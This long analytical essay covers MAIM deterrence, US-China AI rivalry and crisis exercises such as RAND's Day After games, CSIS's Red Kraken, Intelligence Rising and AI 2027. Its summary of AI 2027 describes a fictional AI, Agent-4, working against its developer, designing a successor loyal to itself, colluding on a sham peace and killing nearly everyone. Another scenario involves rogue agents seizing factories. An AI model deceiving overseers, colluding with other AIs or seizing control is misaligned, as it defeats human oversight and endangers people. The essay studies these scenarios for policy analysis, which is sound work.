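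### Objections and replies

*Refining MAIM*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests MAIM against established conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond when someone crosses it. It concludes that MAIM in its current form does not meet these conditions.

An obvious weakness of MAIM is its red line. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nothing in AI development resembles a missile launch. A country could approach superintelligence through many small advances, none of which would justify an attack by itself. A reply defending MAIM, posted beneath the essay, proposes drawing the line at a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. Such a fleet would probably take months to produce results, which would give rivals time to notice and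 disrupt it.

Delaney thinks even that line is blurry, because research becomes automated gradually, but he adds that an ambiguous limit can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what its jets or drones would have to do before a NATO country shot one down, yet it is more cautious than it would be if nobody ever responded. The comparison only partly supports MAIM, because a country cannot easily give up an algorithm it has already discovered, while a pilot who goes too far can turn around within minutes.

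A rival may also fail to detect the progress it is supposed to stop. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Wildeford and Delaney mention underground data centres and training spread over many sites, and note that a government might find every building and still misjudge what the models inside can do. However, Delaney expects Chinese espionage to be good and American security too weak to keep it out, although he grants that tracking current development is easier than predicting its effects. MAIM's defenders would add agreed transparency measures, which would help. But two governments that trust each other enough to disclose what they run in their data centres could probably negotiate limits on AI directly, and would then have less need for threats.

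The victim of sabotage may recover quickly by rebuilding data centres and moving training elsewhere. Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney replies that computing power is still centralised, that a rival can catch up while the victim repairs and hardens its facilities, and that a government that suspected tampering might stop trusting its own models for military work.

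In the earlier example, war settles the dispute for good, but sabotage only postpones the shift in power because the target recovers. If the weakening state can keep the balance even, and so keep half the prize, through sabotage that loses it s in every period, its payoff is (0.5 − s)/0.1, or 5 − 10s. This is better than waiting, which is worth 1.9, as long as s is below 0.31, but better than war only if s is below 0.1, a tenth of the loss from war. Quick recovery therefore does not defeat MAIM outright, but the loss from each period of sabotage has to stay small, and both hardened targets and the risk of retaliation increase it.

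Retaliation could also turn sabotage into war. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which they read as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of a nuclear strike. The usual reply is that sabotage would begin with cyberattacks and minor damage, leaving time to negotiate. Delaney also expects that if China were worried enough to attack, it would accept limits on its own programme, making it easier for the United States to stop.

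Mazarr's deeper objection to the analogy with MAD is that the Cold War balance held because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes the first strike an instrument of policy. MAIM may also reward haste, because a state that reaches superintelligence before it is attacked might then be able to prevent the attack. Mazarr quotes an early RAND critique of MAIM, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), which warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other with near-paranoid intensity and can easily misread what it sees.

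This objection is harder to answer than the others, because clearer red lines and better intelligence would make strikes easier to justify as well as easier to avoid. Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which keeps an opponent from starting something, from compellence, which makes it act or stop, and he considered compellence harder. MAIM would often require compellence, since the research is already under way.

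Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into permanent dominance. They say capable states would probably threaten sabotage in any case, and that stabilising measures are needed to manage those threats. If that is correct, rivals have good reason to discuss their limits, but not necessarily to leave their data centres exposed.

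Leaders' beliefs also affect the risk of preventive attack. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that make preventive war more or less likely and applies them to AGI. The newsletter Import AI summarises the paper as finding that the race raises the risk of war if people believe in powerful AI. It adds that experts who convince policymakers that AGI will transform the world may also give them a motive to attack.

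There is little sign so far of a motive for preventive sabotage in Beijing. According to Mazarr, most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as building the best model. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might even be content for the United States to reach AGI first, because they could copy the technology and expect to put it to better use. They would then have more reason to steal US technology through espionage than to hinder its development through sabotage.

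### Alternatives to the threat of sabotage

Mueller groups the ways to avert a preventive attack into protection, threats of retaliation and positive inducements. Protection is expensive, and an attacker can strike wherever its target is unguarded. Retaliation requires the victim to know who attacked, which is obvious after a missile strike but often unclear after covert sabotage. Inducements, such as shared technology, again face the commitment problem because the giver can take them back. Mueller suggests agreements that provide benefits for as long as the recipient behaves well and leave little to gain from breaking them.

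A state can combine the three approaches, but it cannot both protect its AI industry as fully as possible and leave it vulnerable to reassure a rival. In practice, MAIM and its alternatives differ mainly over which of these to choose. According to Delaney, a government that wanted MAIM to work could build data centres far from cities and military bases, so that sabotage would kill fewer people, and deliberately stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. A government that rejected MAIM would instead harden its data centres and threaten severe retaliation.

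*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), published by RAND, proposes that the United States focus on protecting itself. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and keeping the ability to respond. Under the proposal, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop the means to counter whatever military capabilities AI gives an adversary. The priority is to avoid disaster however the race to AGI goes and to keep decision-makers' options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

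In the worked example, such a strategy would make falling behind less harmful to the weakening state. If good countermeasures held its chance of winning next period at 0.45 instead of 0.2, peace could be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, and the state would have no reason to attack. Unlike a promise from the rival, countermeasures are under the state's own control. But they have to keep pace with capabilities that nobody has yet seen, and some could look offensive to the rival.

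Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, under the name Resilient Equilibrium. It has four elements:

- The United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes, and add confidence-building measures and cooperation against shared dangers, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons.
- The United States learns as much as it can about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, and watches for signs of misuse or loss of control.
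- The United States keeps investing in AI so that it does not fall decisively behind.
- Society as a whole becomes more resilient, through dispersed and defended AI infrastructure, much stronger cybersecurity, disaster recovery and better control of AI systems. Mazarr regards this element as the most important.

A state may later want to break a pledge not to attack, and Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for pledges to be enough. His argument depends more on the expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and will take years to produce usable advantages. This corresponds to the slow decline in the example, where peace holds in every period. If Mazarr is wrong about the pace, restraint becomes much harder to sustain, and he acknowledges that a single profound threshold could change both sides' calculations.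 MAIM's defenders consider such a threshold plausible because once AI automates its own development, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in capability. Much of the dispute about strategy therefore depends on how quickly each side expects AI to advance.

### How the choices change as AGI approaches

*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, divides the competition into four phases. In the first, both countries are pursuing AGI; in the second, one is on the cusp of it; in the third, only one has it; and in the fourth, both do. The study assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and does not forecast when it will arrive. It warns that the phases may blur together if AGI emerges gradually or out of sight, an observation problem that MAIM also faces.

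While the United States and China are still pursuing AGI, their choices mostly concern investment and information. CNAS advises Washington to balance near-term and long-term bets on AI, keep American resources and technology out of China's programme, and learn to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier models. It also wants AGI on the agenda of talks with Beijing. In May 2026, the two countries' leaders told officials to set up a channel for those talks. These aims partly conflict, because China has more reason to fear the next phase if it sees itself as shut out of the technology.

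The commitment problem is most severe when one country is close to reaching AGI. The state that is behind has to decide whether to attack, seek a settlement or accept a period of weakness, and the leading state has to decide whether to slow down or offer assurances. A CNAS study by Jacob Stokes recommends that Washington rehearse such a crisis in an exercise, to work out when and how it might intervene to keep China from reaching AGI. Stokes goes further, arguing that if China came close to AGI first, Washington should consider military strikes on the data centres involved, including preventive ones. Whichever country is behind has an incentive to sabotage the other, although most writing on MAIM casts China as the saboteur.

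In March 2026, during a conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The attack is good evidence that data centres are vulnerable, but because the conflict was already under way, it is weak evidence that a state would start a war over AI.

If only one country has AGI, its rival must try to catch up or limit the damage. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Theft may be less dangerous than a strike because it narrows the gap without destroying anything. For that reason, the pro-MAIM reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay describes stealing model weights as arguably a form of sabotage. According to CNAS, the country with AGI would still have to convert it into economic growth, military capability or influence over information at a reasonable cost, and this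 could fail. The longer the conversion takes, the more time its rival has to respond without force.

Once both countries have AGI, it is too late for either to keep it from the other, and much of the competition would be over how they use it and whose systems other countries adopt. CNAS's advice to counter the spread of authoritarian digital infrastructure and offer other countries alternatives compatible with democracy applies most directly at that stage. Either country could still lose control of an AI, and each would then be exposed to the other's mistakes as well as its own.

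## Crisis exercises with government players

The strategies above depend heavily on what leaders believe about AI and their rivals. Tabletop exercises are one way to study how these beliefs turn into decisions. Participants play decision-makers in an invented crisis that develops over several turns, while researchers record what they argue about and recommend. The participants don't bear the consequences of their recommendations, which are therefore weaker evidence than real decisions. But most of the crises that worry strategists have not happened, so they offer no real decisions to study.

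### A two-hour meeting of the National Security Council

RAND runs the largest published series of these exercises, Infinite Potential, using its "Day After" method. RAND developed the method to study nuclear proliferation and other subjects, and in 1995 applied it to attacks on information networks. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, players in that exercise faced an invented conflict, set around 2000, that pitted Iran against the United States and its allies. RAND ran the exercise six times in five months, revising it along the way. It used the runs to refine its concepts, which did not require the scenario to come true, and no such war occurred.

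The AI version simulates a meeting of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, where the heads of the main departments agree on advice for the president. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours without preparation. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and each player represents the interests of an assigned office without having to imitate anyone who has held it. In the first turn, an expert briefs the group on intelligence and public reports about a crisis, and the players discuss their objectives and the options their fictional staffs have drawn up. In the second turn, the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the facilitator asks the players to reconsider their first decisions. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis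 to what the government could have done earlier.

The events take place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts compare the notes from several runs to identify the issues that determined what players recommended, the capabilities they wished the government had, and the plans (RAND calls them playbooks) they wanted to have ready. RAND expects the United States to make much of its AGI policy in response to incidents, so it wants to find out beforehand what officials would lack.

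By October 2025, RAND had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, according to Rich Girven, who works on the series. That is an average of 13 or 14 players per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

In the four runs that Smith and colleagues describe, 17 of the 50 players were current or former government principals or staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. Everyone in one group of 11 had government experience, but only one person in another group of 12 did. RAND first looked for officials whose offices dealt with AI, then for officials at security agencies that AGI might affect, and then for people recommended by invitees or its own experts. Players recruited this way are likely to know the subject, but they probably also take AGI more seriously than the average official.

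### Two Moonshots

Two Moonshots is the published RAND scenario most directly relevant to a race between rival powers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the scenario. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold that it considers AGI, and asks for direct government support.

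The first event is a plan and the second is a company's claim about its own system. Neither is a release, so players had to decide how far to believe each before choosing a response. The company was asking for help, which gave it a reason to exaggerate. Players wanted the government to have its own ability to understand frontier AI at home and abroad, and an established framework for dealing with the companies that build it.

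Many of the options players discussed would have sped up American AI development. Players debated what was holding AI companies back and often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation. They also saw opportunities to give AI laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Some players recommended measures to counter China's progress, while others preferred an understanding with Beijing.

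Players' recommendations depended largely on what they feared most. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed up the United States. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players also disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. The more strongly they believed it would, the more seriously they considered steps that would help American AI but could destabilise relations with China.

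RAND's two-country race game can quantify this disagreement. In the earlier example, the threshold for restraint fell from 2.4 to 1.2 when the loser's payoff rose from 2 to 6. Two advisers who both put the expected loss from catastrophe at 2 would therefore give opposite advice about a cautious rival if one put the loser's payoff at 2 and the other at 6.

The players also disagreed about how long Washington had to respond, because they meant different things by AGI. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Bypassing them makes inadvertent escalation more likely, because it removes a stage at which someone might point out that Beijing could misread a step.

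A related dilemma arose in exercises about the domestic economy. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026. Players saw that adopting AI faster to keep up with China could worsen unrest at home, while slowing down could weaken the United States' economic and geopolitical position, and they found no easy answer. A government's response to a foreign AI system may therefore depend partly on how much disruption its own public will accept.

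### Cyber Surprise

In Cyber Surprise, China fields an AI system with superior cyber capabilities. This is a deployment shift in the strict sense, and it puts Washington in the position, described earlier, of a government that learns a rival has a private tool for finding flaws in everyone's software. Washington could not buy access to the system and test it, as it could with a commercial release, so it would have to judge the danger from intelligence or from attacks that had already happened.

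RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* covers 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026, using Cyber Surprise and four other scenarios. The others include an energy scenario set in Europe and another on the Korean peninsula. Its conclusions draw on all five scenarios, so they are weak evidence of how officials would respond to a superior Chinese system in particular.

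### When nobody knows who attacked

Robot Insurgency provides the clearest evidence on how a wrong guess could cause escalation, although it starts with an attack rather than a deployment. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupts the rest of the country, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the government learns that the attackers are autonomous AI agents, which have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

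Players' responses in the first turn depended on whom they blamed. They said an attack by China would be an act of war and would call for an assertive response to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might want China in a broad coalition. If an AI had escaped control, the United States would need China's help within days to lock down networks. It could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking Beijing for close cooperation, so a mistake about the attacker could turn a shared emergency into a confrontation between nuclear powers.

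Smith and colleagues also report that players who did not know whether more attacks were coming leaned towards stronger and more disruptive preventive action. Players identified some steps that made sense whoever was behind the attacks, such as hardening military communications and isolating data centres that might have been compromised. In the second turn, their ideas for attacking the rogue agents ranged from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. All four groups wanted a back channel to Beijing in place before any such crisis.

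Attribution was also slow in a scenario about foreign interference. In the seven games covered by RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China exploits American anger about job losses and AI safety, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest from foreign influence and to choose a response soon enough for it to be useful. They also doubted that conventional diplomatic, economic and cyber responses would be enough. Such a campaign would be a problem for MAIM, because a victim that cannot tell sabotage from protest may not recognise the attack as a warning from a rival.

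### An open-weight rival in Europe

Other governments have also held exercises. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025 with a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI). CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* reports on the exercise, which brought together people from government, academia and business.

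The exercises that deal most directly with an open release took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports the results. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of the cabinet. Most of the Robot Insurgency groups had fewer officials.

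In the first turn, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safety constraints.

In the first turn, the government can put some pressure on a company that it supports. For example, it could restrict access to FlowGPT or make public funding and contracts depend on better information about the model's risks. The open release removes almost all of this influence. In the four-stage table's terms, withholding access stops working because criminals can switch to a model with the same capability that no company controls.

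The officials disagreed about when a series of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They later prioritized agreeing on thresholds in advance. These thresholds differ from those in escalation theory, which mark what a rival will not tolerate. A government that declares a national crisis under its own rules may still alarm a rival, especially if the declaration brings emergency powers or new restrictions on foreign models.

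The government also found it difficult to act against FlowGPT's developer, because doing so would have meant admitting a failure of governance and accepting the consequences of turning against a strategic asset. It had no independent way to assess the model, so it relied on a developer that might play down the risks. The exercises suggest that even a government with good reason to restrain its own developer may hesitate if it has put its money and reputation into the company.

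Players also had to decide whether to share intelligence about the threat only with a small group of trusted allies or more broadly, even with potential adversaries. Broad sharing would help more countries defend themselves against a model that is available everywhere, but it could also reveal the sharing countries' vulnerabilities to an adversary.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the RAND scenario, the accidental release of an AI-designed virus causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. They gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning, which would be useful whichever model someone had used.

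The scenario's designers built in the loss of influence in the second European turn by deciding that the open-weight model would match FlowGPT and have few safeguards, so that loss is not a finding. If the open model were a year behind, or needed hardware that few criminals could afford, restricting FlowGPT could still give officials more time. The exercises are better evidence of what officials find hard once that influence is gone.

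### Members of Congress against an AI agent

CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, held on 21 July 2026. Members of both parties from two House of Representatives committees played the US government. An AI agent called Red Kraken played the Chinese government. CSIS had trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

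The exercise began with a crisis over Taiwan in summer 2027, not an AI deployment. In the scenario, China's armed forces have effectively quarantined the island, and US intelligence has detected preparations for cyberattacks on American transport. Over three moves, each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports, railways and airports, and five involved newer weaknesses, such as stolen credentials and manipulated AI systems. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens on it than its opponent did.

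The American team spread its defences widely in the first move. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. The American team then protected the main transport hubs but left commercial services exposed, so Red Kraken added attacks on logistics software and the companies that connect shippers with the military. In the third move, Red Kraken attacked undefended AI systems that forecast demand and schedule cargo, corrupting the data people use to make decisions. CSIS does not describe any disagreement within the American team.

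CSIS concludes that Beijing could use such attacks to delay an American mobilisation, and that the exercise showed how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing. The first conclusion is plausible, but the rules explain much of the result. Suppose each side has 20 tokens and the defender puts two on each of the ten targets. An attacker that responds to this defence needs five tokens to win a target, so it can win four. Any competent attacker would concentrate its tokens, even if it knew nothing about China.

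The claim that Red Kraken mimicked Beijing is harder to accept. CSIS notes that the agent's moves resembled real Chinese operations, but CSIS had trained it on such operations, so some resemblance was to be expected. A better test would compare the agent's choices with Chinese operations outside its training data, or with the choices of China specialists. Other researchers have tested more directly whether language models can stand in for governments at all.

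### The options compared

The table sorts the main options from these exercises by domain and stage.

| Exercise | Option | Domain | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | Check Chinese and company claims about AI | Technical | Assess and warn |
| Two Moonshots | Invest, relax energy rules, share government data with laboratories | Economic, legal, technical | None: acceleration |
| Two Moonshots | Counter China's AI progress | Depends on the measure | Withhold, or a later stage |
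| Two Moonshots | Seek an understanding with China | Diplomatic | None: restraint |
| Robot Insurgency | Mobilise to pre-empt China near Taiwan | Military | Preparation to disable |
| Robot Insurgency | Isolate data centres, shut down vulnerable machines | Technical | Disable, but at home |
| European exercises | Obtain more information from the developer | Economic, legal | Assess and warn |
| European exercises | Restrict access to FlowGPT | Technical, legal | Withhold |
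| European exercises | Harden critical infrastructure | Technical | None: protection |
| Red Kraken (US team) | Defend transport and logistics | Technical | None: protection |
| Red Kraken (AI agent) | Disrupt ports and corrupt logistics data | Technical | Disable |

Many of these options fit none of the four stages because they aim to speed up, protect or coordinate rather than take anything from a rival. Tariffs, mineral bans and other trade measures hardly appear among the main results, which may be due to the format. Most scenarios present an emergency lasting days or weeks, whereas trade rules usually take months to write, and RAND's analysts specifically look for missing capabilities and plans. The rarity of trade measures in the results is therefore weak evidence that a real government would not use them.

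### How far the results can be trusted

Girven describes the goal of RAND's series as "not prediction but preparedness", and the exercises would make poor forecasts. If three of six groups had recommended action against China's programme, the share of possible US governments that would do the same could be anywhere from about 12 to 88 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval), even if the groups were a random sample of those governments. They are not a random sample, and Smith and colleagues slightly changed the scenario and the courses of action between runs, so later groups did not face exactly the same choices.

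The exercises provide even less evidence about what China would do. RAND writes both turns of a Day After scenario in advance, so the Chinese government in the story does not respond to the players. Escalation is an exchange of moves, but this format captures only one side's first reactions. American responses to an invented $200 billion programme also cannot show whether China would start one.

The scenario writers also choose which danger the players face. RAND emphasised loss of control in Robot Insurgency because the possible harm is often described as very large, though how it would happen is unclear, so the players' alarm is not evidence that loss of control is likely. Donors to RAND's work on the series include Good Ventures, Longview, Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, all of whom fund efforts to reduce risks from AI. RAND states that donors have no influence over its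 findings.

Results that do not depend on counting votes are more reliable. One group is enough to notice that the United States cannot easily mobilise against China while asking for China's help, and anyone can check the reasoning. Players in Two Moonshots, the European exercises and the economic scenarios all wanted governments to be able to evaluate frontier AI independently. This agreement is informative because the players came from several countries and faced quite different crises, though RAND's use of much the same method each time makes it weaker evidence.

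RAND could learn more by changing one feature of a scenario at a time. Smith and colleagues suggest that future runs of Robot Insurgency might let players identify the attacker quickly. If RAND kept the rest of the scenario the same and those players made fewer plans for confrontation with China than earlier groups, that would be some evidence that better attribution reduces the risk of escalation.

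Two other RAND games focus on rivalry between states. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about how national leaders deal with the development and deployment of AGI under economic, military and cultural pressure. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's AI progress, and how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take. Breakwater overlaps with the exercise CNAS later recommended to Washington. RAND presents what it learned from early plays of Breakwater as initial observations and hypotheses.

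No player represents an AI developer in a simulated Principals Committee, even in Two Moonshots, where a company's request creates half the crisis. The players can decide to support or restrain the company, but it cannot refuse, bargain or release its model anyway. Corporate interests have a larger part in the game Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) analyses 43 plays of that game.

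## Scenarios and games that include AI companies

In the game Intelligence Rising, companies make their own moves, as governments do. In the standard game, one team plays the United States, one plays China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Baidu or Tencent. More recent games can include OpenAI or DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), and a full game takes four to five hours. All the teams try to develop what the designers call radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

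### How Intelligence Rising works

Each turn, a team divides its research effort between two lines of AI development, one based on language and models of the world and the other on AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. It also chooses up to two policy actions, which players can invent freely. Teams commit to their choices before they know what the others are doing. The facilitator then resolves all the choices at once, considering each team's budget and its scores for soft, hard and cyber power. Each team has its own victory conditions, and in some outcomes everyone loses.

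Teams can keep their research or policy actions secret. Suppose China secretly steals an American company's model in the same turn that Washington announces a chip ban and a programme for unemployed workers. If the theft succeeds, the facilitator tells only the Chinese team. Washington has then used half of its actions to slow a rival that already has the model, and it may plan its next turn still believing that China lacks it. RAND's Day After exercises cannot produce this kind of misjudgement because their turns are scripted.

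The facilitator has a lot of discretion, including over two decisions that can settle a game: whether a state can nationalise a company, and how safe an advanced AI system turns out to be. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators differed in how they made these decisions.

### What the facilitators concluded

The conclusions come from three facilitators who helped design the game, ran it 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024, and co-wrote the paper. After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form describing the main events, but they did so for only 17 games. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms. The facilitators separately listed their answers to three agreed questions, and Saeri then led them in sorting the answers into groups.

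This procedure stops one facilitator's opinion from dominating at the start, but it relies on memory for most of the games. The three facilitators had also exchanged lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

They identified twelve recurring patterns, several of which bear on escalation. Companies generally ended up in a race, and they stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. Theft of model weights or algorithms was among the most common events across all the games. Companies usually sided with their home governments, which produced an American bloc and a Chinese one. When one bloc was about to win, the other often used military action to stop it from deploying its AI. Teams often reached radically transformative AI at the same time, perhaps partly because theft was widespread.

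Agreements to slow down were hard to reach and usually required a government to impose them on its companies. The Chinese team could do this by nationalising companies, while the American team more often formed a partnership with them. Even then, deception was common and trust was hard to establish. Unexpected crises could also sharply change the course of a game. Disruptions to the chip supply, for example, slowed AI development without stopping it and made relations less stable. This casts doubt on the hope that a chip embargo could bring a long period of calm.

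Some of these patterns may partly result from the games' rules. The facilitators found that governments were slow and mostly reacted to events, but a government with two actions per turn cannot act on a third problem, however alert its leaders are. The designers limited actions deliberately to make attention scarce, as it is in real governments, but nobody can tell from these games how much of the slowness came from that limit.

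The players were also an unusual group. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, which takes risks from AI very seriously, and at least 39 of the 43 games included people working in, or training for, AI development or governance. Facilitators ran 21 games in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States and none in China. In the games, China was generally more consistent and rational than the United States in reducing risk, so this result mostly reflects how Western players imagine China. Even American players found it hard to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president.

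War on the Rocks distinguishes games meant to teach from games meant to answer a question, and notes that designers increasingly intend some of the second kind to be played repeatedly so that planners can draw inferences from them. Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game. Its 43 sessions show that a sequence such as race, theft and military strike makes sense to informed people who are trying to win, but they provide little evidence of how likely that sequence is.

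The facilitators also report that the games made them much more worried about a war over AI, and more willing to accept China winning the race if an agreement guaranteed the autonomy of Western states.

### The chain of responses in AI 2027

The best-known written scenario about an AI race is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. *AI 2027* was written one period at a time by asking what would plausibly happen next, and it draws on about 25 tabletop exercises. It mainly follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

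In mid-2026, China is short of computing power, partly because of American chip controls. Its government starts to merge the country's AI research around DeepCent and sends most new chips to a single secure site at a nuclear power plant. In early 2027, OpenBrain develops a model called Agent-2, tells the US government about it and decides not to release it, but China steals the model's weights.

When the US government discovers the theft, it adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and launches cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little immediate damage because China has cut the site off from outside networks. Both countries then move forces around Taiwan.

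By July, OpenBrain's American competitors have fallen behind and are lobbying for rules to slow it down. The president sides with OpenBrain, which announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a cheaper version of its latest model. In August, American officials draw up plans to hand the competitors' computing power to OpenBrain and, if necessary, to bomb Chinese data centres. China's leader puts off drastic action but orders riskier espionage and preparations for sabotage, which could include a blockade or invasion of Taiwan.

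In October, a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, appears to be working against the company's intentions. Foreign governments demand a pause. The US government places OpenBrain under a committee of officials and company leaders. It also considers replacing the chief executive, but drops the idea when employees protest. The committee must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while China is only months behind.

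The scenario has two endings. In the first, the committee keeps Agent-4 running. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, the American and Chinese AIs arrange a sham peace between their countries, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone. In the second, the committee shuts Agent-4 down, keeps the American lead by giving OpenBrain its competitors' computing power, and brings in outside researchers to build systems that people can understand. The United States then reaches a deal with China, whose own AI secretly betrays it. Humanity survives, but a few people on the committee hold enormous power.

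The fictional conflict moves quickly from one of the four stages to the next. The United States has long withheld chips from China. When China harms it by stealing a model, the United States attempts sabotage almost immediately. RAND's Breakwater game is about this decision to sabotage a rival.

Most of China's moves make OpenBrain stronger at home. After the theft, the government protects it. Fear of China also helps it defeat its competitors' lobbying and, in the second ending, brings it their computing power. OpenBrain loses independence mainly because of a domestic scandal. If real governments behaved this way, a developer would benefit from keeping attention on the foreign threat, and officials would have to account for that when judging its warnings.

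All this depends on one company in one country having a clear lead. If three American companies were equally advanced, a committee in charge of one of them could not stop the other two, so it could not choose between the endings.

### How the pace has held up

In February 2026, Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on track. They had considered 2027 the most likely single year rather than a firm date, and their median estimates were somewhat later.

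If the whole story moved at 65 per cent of its speed from April 2025, the theft of Agent-2 would happen around the end of 2027 or early 2028 instead of in February 2027. The eight months between the theft and the committee would become about twelve. Governments would have more time to negotiate, but a year is still short for a treaty between two countries that distrust each other.

The comparison tests only the beginning of the story, and nearly all the escalation comes after 2025. A correct forecast of coding ability or data-centre spending would not show that a president would respond to a theft with cyberattacks.

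### A game in which somebody plays the AI

The AI Futures Project also runs a tabletop game, in which players take the roles of governments, companies and AI systems. Because a person plays the AI, it can lie to the other players, who have to judge its behaviour for themselves. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, the facilitator decides whether an advanced system is safe.

One player's account of a game with an AI role describes a power struggle inside an American AI laboratory, in which it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the AI's standing instructions. The account is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a government that takes over a company by legal order might gain control of the board without controlling the model.

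Later in the same game, conventional missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan more important, because its chip factories were the main source of replacements. Suppose Taiwan's monthly output adds 5 per cent to the world's stock of AI chips. If strikes destroy 60 per cent of the stock, the same output adds 12.5 per cent a month to what is left. A government that bombed data centres to avoid a larger war would therefore make Taiwan, the territory most likely to trigger such a war, more valuable. This follows from the arithmetic, whether or not the game was typical.

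### What companies add

The games and scenarios in which companies act for themselves point to several ways in which escalation might differ.

Companies can hide their activities from their own governments. In the game Intelligence Rising, a company can promise restraint and secretly continue its research. If the US government has meanwhile assured a rival that American development has slowed, the rival may discover the research and conclude that the US lied. The US government would have crossed the rival's threshold without knowing about the research.

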